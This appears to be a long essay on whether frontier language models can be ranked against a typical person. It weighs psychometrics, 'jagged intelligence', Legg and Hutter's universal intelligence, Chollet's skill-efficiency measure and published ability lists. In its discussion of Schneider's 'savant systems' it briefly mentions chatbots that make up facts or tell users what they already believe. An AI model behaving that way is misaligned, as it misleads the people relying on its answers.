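# Comparing AI with human intelligence when their strengths and weaknesses differ

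## Why AI and human abilities are hard to rank

People who compare artificial intelligence (AI) with human intelligence usually want to know whether a given system is below, level with or above a typical person, meaning the median adult in a representative sample. A single test score often ranks two people fairly well, because people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. An AI system may be far better than nearly everyone at one task and worse than most people at another, in which case there is no obvious way to rank it against a typical person.

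The AI systems compared here are frontier language models, the most capable large language models at a given time. A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that developers first train on a vast body of text. As Melanie Mitchell explains in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), the network receives a passage with its last word missing and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. A separate training program then adjusts the numbers so that the actual word becomes more probable. Further training turns this text predictor into a model that can hold a conversation or write software. Human workers pick the best of several answers, and developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model works through thousands of problems and is trained to favour the methods that lead to right answers.

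Researchers measure AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for example, has more than eight thousand elementary-school math word problems, and a model's score is the share it gets right. A set of scores on separate abilities is called a profile. People who take a battery of mental tests get profiles too, but psychologists can often replace a person's profile with one number and lose surprisingly little information.

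### Why one score works fairly well for people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman discovered that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to require different skills. The general factor, or *g*, is a statistical summary of these positive correlations. According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021), John Carroll re-analysed more than 400 twentieth-century studies, including some by researchers who had reported finding no general factor. He found positive correlations in every study, with *g* accounting for around 40% of the differences between people, sometimes more. The rest of the variation comes from narrower domains such as memory or speed, from skills specific to one test, and from measurement error.

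If two abilities correlate at 0.5, a person's score on one only loosely predicts their score on the other. Psychologists express scores in standard deviations, a unit for the usual spread around the average. On a bell-shaped curve, about 16% of people are more than one standard deviation above average, and about 2% are more than two above. In these units, the best prediction of a second score is the first score multiplied by the correlation, so someone two standard deviations above average on one ability is expected to be one above average on the other. That is a real advantage, but roughly one in eight such people will score below average on the second test.

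A person's total score on several tests predicts their score on another test better than a single test does. If eleven tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, the total of ten of them correlates with the eleventh at about 0.67. Deary and colleagues report that when a large sample of people takes two different and varied batteries of tests, the two general factors correlate highly, so people rank in much the same order on either battery. Test results at age 11 also correlate with national examination results at 16, in some studies as highly as 0.8, and intelligence scores correlate moderately with performance at work.

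Nobody knows what causes *g*. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, showed how the correlations could arise without a single underlying ability, and researchers still disagree about whether intelligence is one quantity. Whichever view is right, the predictions depend on the person belonging to the population in which psychologists measured the correlations.

Below *g*, psychologists often separate two broad abilities, a distinction dating back to Raymond Cattell. Crystallized ability is command of what a person has already learned, such as vocabulary, general knowledge and some number skills. *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* (2024) defines fluid ability as the use of deliberate procedures on new problems that earlier knowledge cannot resolve. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard test of fluid ability, requires the test-taker to infer a rule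 from abstract patterns.

People's average vocabulary and general knowledge hold fairly steady from young adulthood into later life, while their average scores on tests of fluid ability decline from young or middle adulthood onwards. Few tasks depend on only knowledge or only fluid ability, however. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (2020) gives the example of naming as many words as possible from one category, which requires both knowing the words and searching memory for them efficiently. In a machine, the nearest counterparts to knowledge and fluid ability are recall, which is producing facts or methods already learned, and novel reasoning, which is solving problems that those facts and methods do not already settle.

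### Why the inference fails for a machine

A person with a deep knowledge of law, medicine and Byzantine history probably learns quickly and reasons well, since few people could acquire so much knowledge otherwise. A language model acquires its knowledge from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its score on a knowledge test doesn't imply that it has those other abilities. Mitchell points out that human tests rest on assumptions nobody had reason to write down, such as that the test-taker has not memorised large portions of the internet.

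Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the point in general form. Strap a heart rate monitor to a robot arm and it may return a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of zero would not mean that it had died. Behind the analogy is a model that test designers use for each item:

score on the item = intercept + loading × ability + noise

A test item's loading is the strength of its link to the hidden ability being measured. Test designers estimate loadings from the answers of a defined group of people. If the loadings differ for another group, the same score doesn't give the same information about the ability. Measurement invariance is the condition that the whole relation between ability and scores is the same in both groups. Psychologists check for it before comparing, for example, speakers of different languages. Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers have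 mostly skipped this check when comparing people with language models.

They conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and build new ones. That goes further than the argument requires. Their main worked example is a personality questionnaire, where no answer is correct. On an ability test, the number of problems solved is a fact about person and machine alike, and Sühr and colleagues themselves allow that such comparisons can be informative. What fails is the step from that number to abilities outside the test. (Whether scores across many AI models show a general factor of their own is a separate question; even if they do, the human correlations would not carry over.)

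An invented example makes the consequence for ranking plain. The numbers are standard deviations above or below the adult average.

| Ability | Ana | Ben | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | +1.0 | −0.5 | +4.0 |
| Mathematics | +1.5 | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| Reasoning about new puzzles | +1.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Visual perception | +0.5 | 0.0 | −3.0 |

Ana is ahead of Ben on all four abilities, so she ranks above him whatever weight each ability gets. The AI system's rank depends entirely on how much we decide each ability matters. With equal weights, its average is 0.75, between Ana's 1.0 and Ben's −0.25. If general knowledge counts twice, its average rises to 1.4, ahead of Ana. If visual perception counts three times instead, its average falls to −0.5, behind Ben. In real pairs of people, the lower-ranked person is often ahead on an ability or two, but human abilities are positively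 correlated, which limits how much the choice of weights can change the ranking.

The strengths and weaknesses of AI models can change from one generation to the next. The AI column doesn't show this, because it follows the popular picture of a machine that knows everything and reasons poorly about anything new. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) places Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro, the next generation, was 2.29 above average in mathematics and 0.47 above on the puzzles, so a clear weakness had become a mild strength. Two benchmarks are very little to base a profile on, and the paper uses them only to illustrate its method. The human groups also differ, since the mathematics average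 comes from expert performers, so the mathematics figures probably understate how far the models are above a typical adult.

### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged intelligence"

Long before language models, researchers noticed that the tasks that are hard for machines differ from those that are hard for people. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This contrast became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that perception and movement feel effortless because they are the product of a very long history of natural selection, while abstract thought is recent and seems hard only because people have not yet mastered it.

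Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, disputes the paradox in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). He argues that nobody has tested it and that a fair test would need a sample of all tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines (tic-tac-toe) and many are hard for both (predicting stock prices), but researchers find neither kind interesting and rarely discuss them. Leaving them out makes the remaining tasks seem to follow a rule that what is easy for people is hard for machines. He adds that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until object recognition improved abruptly around 2012 and 2013. This is a good case against using the paradox to forecast which abilities AI will gain next. It does not refute the weaker claim that how hard a task is for people is an unreliable guide to how hard it is for a machine, and that claim is enough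 to undermine any ranking of AI against people.

The word "jagged" entered the discussion through a study of office work, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), first circulated as a working paper in September 2023. The researchers randomly assigned 758 management consultants to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write instructions for it. On 18 realistic tasks within the model's abilities, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work. On another task, which the researchers chose because it was beyond the model's abilities, consultants with AI were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution than those without. One hand-picked task is not enough to estimate how common such failures are. But the consultants were working in their own field and tended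 to rely on the AI too much, which suggests that the boundary of the model's abilities was hard to see even for experts. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called this boundary the jagged technological frontier because tasks that seem equally difficult to people fall on opposite sides of it.

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, introduced the term "jagged intelligence" in July 2024. Leading models could already solve complex mathematics problems, but he gave the example of one that answered wrongly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. O'Toole (2026) reports in *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, that Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consulting study, replied within three minutes with a link to it. Karpathy answered that he might have come across it before.

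Karpathy contrasted this with the human brain, in which he said knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood (quoted in Metz, 2026, *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*). In his *2025 LLM Year in Review* (December 2025), he attributed the difference to how the two kinds of mind come about. Language models differ from animals in architecture, training data and, above all, what the training rewards, so there is little reason to expect the same mix of abilities.

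### People are uneven too

"All highly correlated" overstates how closely human abilities are related. *Intraindividual Variability in Executive Function Performance in Healthy Adults* (Buczylowska and Petermann, 2018) measured the gap between each person's best and worst results on six tests of planning, judgment, verbal fluency and related skills, using a sample of 444 healthy adults in Germany. The average gap was two standard deviations. With the effect of age removed, 15% of people had a gap of more than three standard deviations, and only 4% had a gap of one or less. The tests correlated at only 0.25 on average. Six unrelated scores would give an average gap of about 2.5 standard deviations, so people's results were not much more even than if the tests had been unrelated.

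Human abilities are uneven too, so Morris and colleagues call a model jagged only insofar as its strengths and weaknesses depart from the usual human pattern. By this definition, a model equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every ability would be perfectly smooth. Models depart from the human pattern partly in the size of their strengths, such as a breadth of knowledge no person has, and partly in where their gaps fall. In people, tests with similar content correlate most strongly, so someone who can solve hard mathematics problems can be trusted to compare two decimals. Karpathy had in mind models that could solve such problems but could not be trusted with the comparison. In a similar later case reported by Metz, a software engineer told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive, and they advised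 him to walk. Metz adds that many of the weaknesses people pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 had disappeared by April 2026, so any particular example goes out of date quickly.

The definition uses people as the standard. Béchard (2025), in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, objects that this is why AI looks uneven and people do not. Humans would look lopsided on a scale built around machines, because they reason adaptably but their skulls limit how much they can store. Béchard is right that jaggedness is a difference between two profiles rather than a defect in one of them. But people are the relevant standard for judging whether a system is smarter than a typical person.

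To make a sound comparison, an evaluator must first define what "smarter than a typical person" means. The evaluator then chooses the abilities and a test for each, and obtains results from a suitable group of people on the same tests. Next, the evaluator checks whether high scores reflect recall or reasoning, whether the test items represent the tasks that the conclusion is about, and how reliably the system succeeds under stated conditions. The evaluator can then place the scores on a scale defined by human performance and, finally, decide whether they support a single verdict at all.

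## Deciding what "smarter than a typical person" means

"Smarter than a typical person" can mean at least five different things, and an AI system may fit one meaning but not another.

| Reading | What it claims | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | The system is at least as good on every ability compared, and better on at least one | Results for both sides on every ability in the list, with no shortfall |
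| Higher weighted total | The system's scores add up to more once each ability has a weight | The same results, a common scale and defensible weights |
| Success at more goals in more environments | The system achieves more across a wide range of situations | Results on a sample of situations, and a defensible way of drawing the sample |
| Faster learning | The system needs less prior knowledge and practice to pick up a new skill | Tasks new to both sides, and a record of what each knew and how much it practised |
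| Greater practical effect | The system changes more in the world | Evidence of outcomes, with resources and number of copies held fixed |

### Dominance and weighted totals

Dominance is the strictest reading and the easiest to defend, because a system that is behind on no ability comes out ahead however much each ability matters. But the claim fails if the typical person does better on even one ability, and a longer list makes that more likely. If two parties are equally likely to be ahead on each ability, and the abilities are unrelated, the chance that one or the other is ahead on all of them is one in eight for four abilities and about one in 500 for ten.

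If the list includes every environment that a computer could simulate, no agent dominates another, as Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Two agents that behave differently must at some point choose different actions in the same situation. We can build an environment that leads up to that situation and then gives full reward forever for one agent's choice and nothing for the other's. Such an environment can be built to favour either agent, so neither is at least as good as the other everywhere. Nobody would put these contrived environments on a test, but the proof shows that dominance is always relative to a list, and whoever draws up the list decides a good part of the answer.

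A weighted total lets strengths make up for weaknesses, so it always gives an answer, but someone has to choose the weights. A system is ahead under every set of positive weights exactly when it dominates, meaning it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. If it is behind on any ability, some set of weights puts it behind overall, and the comparison then depends on whether anyone would seriously defend those weights.

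### Success at goals in many environments

One way to avoid a hand-picked list is to include every environment and let a mathematical rule set the weights. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter attempted this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They start from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = sum over all μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

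- π is the agent, which can be a person or a machine. Formally it is a rule for choosing the next action from everything observed so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule for which observations and rewards follow the agent's actions. One simple example is a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
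- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Every extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.
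- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted total of its rewards.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all be weighted equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data. They point out that intelligence tests already reward this preference. The correct answer for the next number in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

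The formula handles some easy cases well. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very high reward at chess. But chess is a fairly complex environment and so has a small weight, and Deep Blue fails in nearly every other environment. Legg and Hutter therefore rank it below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations.

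However, the ranking depends on the weights as much as on the agents. Each weight is based on the length of the environment's shortest program, which depends on the programming language (strictly, on a choice of reference machine). In an invented case with only two environments, the coin game and chess, a simple learner gets a reward of 0.5 in the coin game and 0 at chess, while a chess specialist gets 0 in the coin game and 1 at chess. In one language, the coin game takes 3 bits to describe and chess takes 10, so the learner scores 0.0625 and the specialist about 0.001. In another language, which has chess as a built-in command, chess takes 2 bits and the coin game takes 5. With the same rewards, the specialist now scores 0.25 and the learner about 0.016.

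Legg and Hutter note that switching languages changes an environment's complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable languages. That may be good enough for measuring complexity, but a difference of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of a million. Leike and Hutter proved that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some choice of weights puts it as close as you like to the top score. Another choice gives a score close to zero to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which has the highest possible score under the weights it was designed for. This choice puts nearly all the weight on an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever.

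Leike and Hutter agree that these choices are unnatural, but they report that attempts to define a natural choice have failed. This weakens the reply that a sensible language would never produce such choices. Requiring the language to be easy to translate into a standard one still requires choosing the standard. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran makes the general point that a high score means doing well on average under one particular probability distribution over problems, so it is "universal" only if one such distribution is objectively correct.

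Even ordinary choices of language give a measure that suits this question badly. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. The situations a typical person faces, such as settling an argument between two colleagues or cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, would take enormously long programs to describe, so they would barely affect the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition, and both positions seem right to me.

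Another problem is that no program can compute K exactly, which is why Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe building a real test from the definition as "not straightforward". An evaluator who wants to compare a system with a typical person would do better to sample situations by how often people meet them, or by how much depends on them. This is sensible, but the result is still a weighted total, with situations in place of abilities.

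### Learning new skills from little experience

Legg and Hutter's formula rewards learning within each environment but doesn't account for what the agent already knew. The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a measure of intelligence must account for this prior knowledge. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used some general ability to learn it. A machine's developers can instead give it skill by building in their own solution or supplying unlimited training data.

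His extreme example is a lookup table that stores an action for every situation it has met and, in a new situation, uses the action for the most similar stored one. With enough data, such a table could master any video game without being able to do anything else. A real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players, though in a simplified version with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

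Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a chosen scope of tasks. Roughly, each task in the scope contributes

value of the task × skill reached × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average of these contributions. (The full formula also allows for the different courses of training that a system might go through.) Priors are the share of a good solution that the system's starting knowledge already supplies. Experience is the relevant new information that it receives while practising. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing even with the system's starting knowledge and the simplest program that handles the practice problems perfectly.

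In a made-up example, a person and a machine reach the same skill at a new game. The person starts with 10% of the solution, gets another 40% from practice and works out the remaining 50%, for a score of 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The machine starts with 80%, gets 10% from practice and works out 10%, for a score of 0.1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.11. The person scores nine times as high, even though the machine needed only a quarter of the practice. Stored knowledge lowers the machine's score because it adds to the bottom of the fraction and leaves less to work out, which makes the top smaller. Only knowledge relevant to the task has this effect, so memorising Byzantine history barely lowers a model's score on a puzzle about coloured grids.

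To test for this kind of intelligence, evaluators need tasks that are new to both the AI and the people, and they need to know what relevant knowledge each already has. Chollet proposes tasks that assume only the knowledge people seem to be born with, about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry, and he designed his ARC puzzles this way. Evaluators also have to decide when to start counting experience. If they start on the day of the test, they are comparing a trained model with an educated adult, but if they start at the very beginning, they are comparing a blank network with a newborn, and all of the model's training text counts as experience. A model could do well in the first comparison and badly in the second.

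*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. I think the doubt is justified. Legg and Hutter raise the case of a young child, who adapts quickly to new situations but makes mistakes that an adult would know to avoid. The child might well be more intelligent than the adult by Chollet's definition, but few people would call a four-year-old smarter than her parents. Chollet does not present his definition as the only correct one, and it is a good guide to whether a system will cope with work that nobody prepared it for, which is a narrower matter but a very important one. The definition still depends on weights, because its formula includes the value of each task, and Chollet says that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective".

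### Practical effect in the world

Some people who worry about AI risk think they can skip the dispute over definitions. In *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that they don't need to state exactly how intelligent ChatGPT, humans and fruit flies are. They say it is enough for their purposes that AI systems are getting better at a widening range of skills and will eventually surpass people at skills of immense practical importance.

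OpenAI's charter similarly describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Brock (2026) objects in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that economic value depends on what people will pay for. A translator does not become less intelligent when machine translation drives down her rates, and a firm could earn $100 billion from a product that nobody would call a mind.

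Brock's objection is sound, and it applies to effects in general. A virus can kill millions of people and shut down economies without any intelligence. The effect of an AI system also depends on how many copies are running, how much money it can spend and what its owners allow it to do, so comparing its total effect with that of one typical person mostly compares their resources. When those are held fixed, practical effect is a good thing to measure. Direct evidence is a better guide than an intelligence score to whether a system could run a company or break into a bank.

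### The case against a single scale

Much discussion of AI assumes that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, on a single line. This ranking puts narrow systems such as chess programs near the bottom, human-level AI further up, and superintelligence, which exceeds people in virtually every domain, at the top. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel call this the linear model and reject it. They argue that "human-level intelligence" is a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard, and that any single score depends on arbitrary weights.

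The complaint that the standard keeps shifting is the weakest. People once regarded mastery of chess as a pinnacle of intellect, then changed their minds when machines achieved it. Chollet has a good explanation of why this was reasonable. Skill at chess is evidence that a person can learn many other things. People had assumed the same was true of machines, and Deep Blue showed that it wasn't. An evaluator can also prevent further shifting by writing down the standard before seeing the results.

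There are strong reasons not to treat human intelligence as general in an absolute sense. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, Chilson and Schwitzgebel write, "despite being bad at spelling", and humans cannot detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Chollet points out that people are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points, but do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb when they have to find the longest route. These reasons matter much less when the question is whether a system is smarter than a typical person at the things people need to do, since that question openly takes people as the standard.

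The argument about weights is much more serious. One could measure a system's intelligence by sorting all cognitive tasks into types, giving each type a weight and combining the system's results into one number, perhaps with a penalty for serious incompetence at anything important. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that if one such model gives the system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

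I agree about the number, but two models can give different numbers for every system and still put the same one of two systems ahead. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves rank chess machines as narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". So their argument rules out a complete ranking of all minds but allows a partial one, in which only some pairs have a definite order. Easwaran similarly thinks that humans are clearly more general than thermostats and calculators, but that some animals, corporations and neural networks are too different from us for either side to count as more general.

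They also draw on Howard Gardner's view that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in humans. That view is hard to reconcile with the positive correlations John Carroll found in every study he re-analysed, but their argument about machines doesn't depend on it. Brock adds that nobody has shown intelligence to be a quantity, with amounts that can be added together. If he is right, "twice as intelligent" is meaningless, though "more intelligent" could still make sense. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals by which scratches which, without measuring how much harder one is than another.

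Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose thinking of AI as "strange intelligence", in contrast to the "familiar intelligence" of beings that think like us. Even a very capable strange intelligence will sometimes fail at things that look obvious to people. One bizarre mistake therefore does not refute a claim of broad ability, just as optical illusions do not show that humans are unintelligent. A high score on an IQ test does not establish such a claim either. On the dominance reading, though, such a mistake can be decisive if it reflects a real and lasting weakness.

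In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) describes today's language models as "savant systems". They have a general intelligence, since they integrate material across many subjects, but they combine extreme abilities with significant deficits. A chatbot can write a ten-page paper in seconds, but it may also make up facts or tell users what they already believe. Schneider uses "hyperintelligent" to cover both savant systems and superintelligent ones. She argues that a savant system could lose its deficits one by one and become superintelligent without ever having had a human profile. Many people assume that AI will first match a normal human across the board, but developers would have to "dumb down" a savant system to make it do so, and they have no reason to. I find this convincing, and it means that we can't count on seeing a human-like machine as a warning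 before superintelligence arrives. Schneider's examples come from models available by early 2025, and a particular model is still a savant only if it still has significant deficits.

### Replies to the objection

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that intelligence consists of many skills. If I am better at composing music and my sister is better at writing novels, there may be no fact about which of us is smarter. But if I am better at one thing and she is better at two thousand, they think it becomes "a little silly" to insist that we are equally smart or that we can't be compared.

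This is right up to a point. If the margins are similar in size, my one skill would have to matter about two thousand times as much as each of hers to put me ahead. But the argument depends on how we count skills. Two thousand kinds of arithmetic problem are not two thousand skills, and a single skill can matter a great deal if many others depend on it. For example, a brilliant analyst who cannot tell when she is wrong needs someone to check all of her work. The reply therefore settles the lopsided cases, but an evaluator still has to find out whether the comparison between a particular AI system and a typical person is lopsided.

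Another reply is that a threshold can be real even if nobody can say exactly where it is. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a post on the blog AGI Friday, quotes a parody paper which argues that machines can never be larger than humans, because "largeness" might mean height, weight or volume. The post also points out that a growing child becomes smarter than a chimp at some point, even though it would be hard to name the exact day.

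The parody is funny because a cargo ship is larger than a person on all of these measures. It works much less well for a kilometre of sewing thread, which is far longer than a person and far lighter. More careful measurement won't settle which is larger, because the problem is conflicting measures rather than a blurry boundary. Similarly, a vague threshold for being smarter than a person makes sense when a system is gaining on people in every ability, but it doesn't help while some abilities are far above the human level and others are far below.

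The post defines AGI as the point at which we can no longer identify ways in which AI is less capable than humans, which is close to dominance. It then concedes that adult humans are not smarter than chimps in every way, but argues that this stops mattering once humans can irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases. That may well be true, but this argument relies on practical effect rather than dominance.

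In late 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao criticised a popular two-dimensional diagram of human and AI abilities. He wrote that the space of cognitive tasks has an extremely large number of dimensions, and that AI tools already beat human experts in many directions, though these were still sparse within that space. He also thought it misleading to draw human ability as a round disk, since human performance, like AI performance, is uneven across tasks.

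Weak correlations between abilities, rather than the number of abilities, prevent a ranking. If performance on every task rose and fell together, one number would describe a million dimensions well. This matters more for AI systems, because we can infer much less about their other abilities from their strengths than we can for a person. Tao's point about people is still a useful warning. The typical person is a median calculated separately for each ability, and hardly anyone is close to the median on all of them.

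### When "neither is smarter" is the right answer

"Neither is smarter" is a different claim from "they are equally smart". If two parties were equal, a small improvement to one would put it ahead. The invented AI system from earlier is far above the average adult in knowledge and mathematics, somewhat below in reasoning about new puzzles and far below in visual perception. It is ahead with equal weights and behind if vision counts three times. Raising its mathematics score from +3 to +3.5 changes neither result. If both sets of weights are defensible, then the system was never equal to the average adult, and neither is smarter overall.

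On the dominance reading, neither side is smarter if each is ahead on something. That is true of a great many pairs of people, including some that everyone would readily rank, so dominance is too strict to be the ordinary meaning of "smarter". It is still the best evidence when it occurs, because it makes the dispute over weights irrelevant. A weighted total is still usable despite Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection if the verdict stays the same under all the weights a reasonable person might defend, and the same is true of success across environments. Faster learning and practical effect can still answer narrower questions, about a stated scope of new tasks and a stated outcome respectively. A system can clearly lead on either one even when the overall comparison has no answer.

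An overall answer can also emerge as a system improves. If the invented system's vision score rises from −3 to −1, the system is ahead of the average adult both with equal weights and with vision counted three times. It still has two weaknesses, but ranking it below the average adult now requires giving them far more weight than before. Reducing a serious weakness can settle a comparison that another gain in mathematics would leave unresolved.

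## Choosing the abilities and the tests

A comparison can find weaknesses only in the abilities it covers. If it leaves out long-term memory, a system that forgets everything between conversations won't score any lower for it. Psychologists, AI laboratories and researchers who study work have all drawn up lists of abilities, and each list suits a somewhat different question.

### Abilities found in human test scores

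Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, arranges human mental abilities in a hierarchy. General intelligence is at the top, above broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and visual processing. Each broad ability covers several narrow ones, such as induction or spatial scanning.

Psychologists found this structure through factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden variables that could account for the correlations among many tests. Suppose two vocabulary tests correlate at 0.7, as do two tests of mentally rotating shapes, but each vocabulary test correlates with each rotation test at only 0.3. A single general factor can't reproduce these correlations, but a general factor plus a verbal and a spatial one can. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that revisions in the late 1990s and 2000s moved almost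 all the major intelligence tests given one-to-one towards CHC theory.

That is a good reason to use the list for people, but it can miss abilities that matter for machines, because factor analysis can only find abilities on which people differ. Practically every adult knows that a cup still exists after someone shuts it in a cupboard, so no battery of adult tests would reveal a factor for that knowledge. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about hiring. Employers test for the abilities that distinguish candidates and take the basic ones for granted, which is safe with adult humans but not with AI.

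Hendrycks and colleagues used CHC theory to define artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". They adapted the theory into ten abilities worth ten points each and scored two OpenAI models on them.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture and current affairs |
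| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Nowhere |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Nowhere |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Induction; working out unstated rules from feedback |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, images and video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Made-up facts; some kinds of fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning and scanning; some perception and image generation |
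| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm and music; some voice quality |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |

These scores are out of date, since newer models have replaced both. They are also rough, because Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples instead of specifying a fixed set of test items, so different graders could reach different scores. A full score requires mastering everything on the list, including calculus, so a typical adult would probably fall short too.

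The zeros have different causes. GPT-4 scored zero on vision and hearing because the version Hendrycks and colleagues assessed could not take in images or sound. The zero for long-term memory storage concerns learning from experience. Sample questions ask for the main conflict in a film from last weekend, or a summary of the novel draft the user shared yesterday. Developers can compensate for this weakness by putting the earlier material back into the model's input each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call this workaround a "capability contortion", in which one strength covers for a missing ability. They argue that it is expensive and fails on work that builds on weeks of accumulated context.

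### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, drew up another list of ten for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Besides test scores, they drew on laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of the mind. Eight of their faculties are building blocks:

- perception
- generation (producing speech, text or actions)
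- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking)
- executive functions (planning, inhibition and flexible switching)

Problem solving and social cognition complete the list, and both combine several of the others.

Different systems would do well on the two lists. Knowledge, literacy and mathematics make up 30 of the 100 points in the Hendrycks framework, and these are the areas where models gain most from their training data. DeepMind's list treats knowledge of the world as one part of memory, and includes attention and metacognition as separate abilities. A system that knows a lot but can't tell when it is wrong will therefore do better on the Hendrycks list. Hendrycks and colleagues also count speed as an ability, whereas Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

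They also disagree about workarounds. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose a system's parts and people never use the model without those tools. They admit that, awkwardly, this makes the same model seem more intelligent when it has better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Testing the whole system is surely right for a claim about a product. A system that keeps a file of saved notes might then earn some of the memory points that Hendrycks and colleagues withhold, provided it can answer the question about last weekend's film.

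Burnell and colleagues set several requirements for the tests. Each task should target a particular ability, because failure on a task that needs five abilities doesn't show which one was lacking. Developers should never have seen the items, since a system trained on the solutions can pass without the ability. Tasks should range from easy to hard for people, because some things people find easy are hard for AI, and a test of only expert questions would miss them. The format should vary too (multiple choice and open answers, text and images), because quirks of a single format can raise or lower scores for both people and machines. They also want an independent body to audit the tasks and results, and a broad sample of adults to take the same tests.

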